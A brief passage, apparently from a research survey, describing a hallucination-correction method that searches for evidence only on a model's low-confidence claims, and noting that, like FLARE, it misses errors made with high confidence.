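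Varshney and colleagues combine confidence and evidence in a way that needs fewer searches. They search for evidence only on claims where the model's confidence is low, then use that evidence to decide whether each claim needs correcting. But, as with FLARE, this misses errors the model makes with high confidence.
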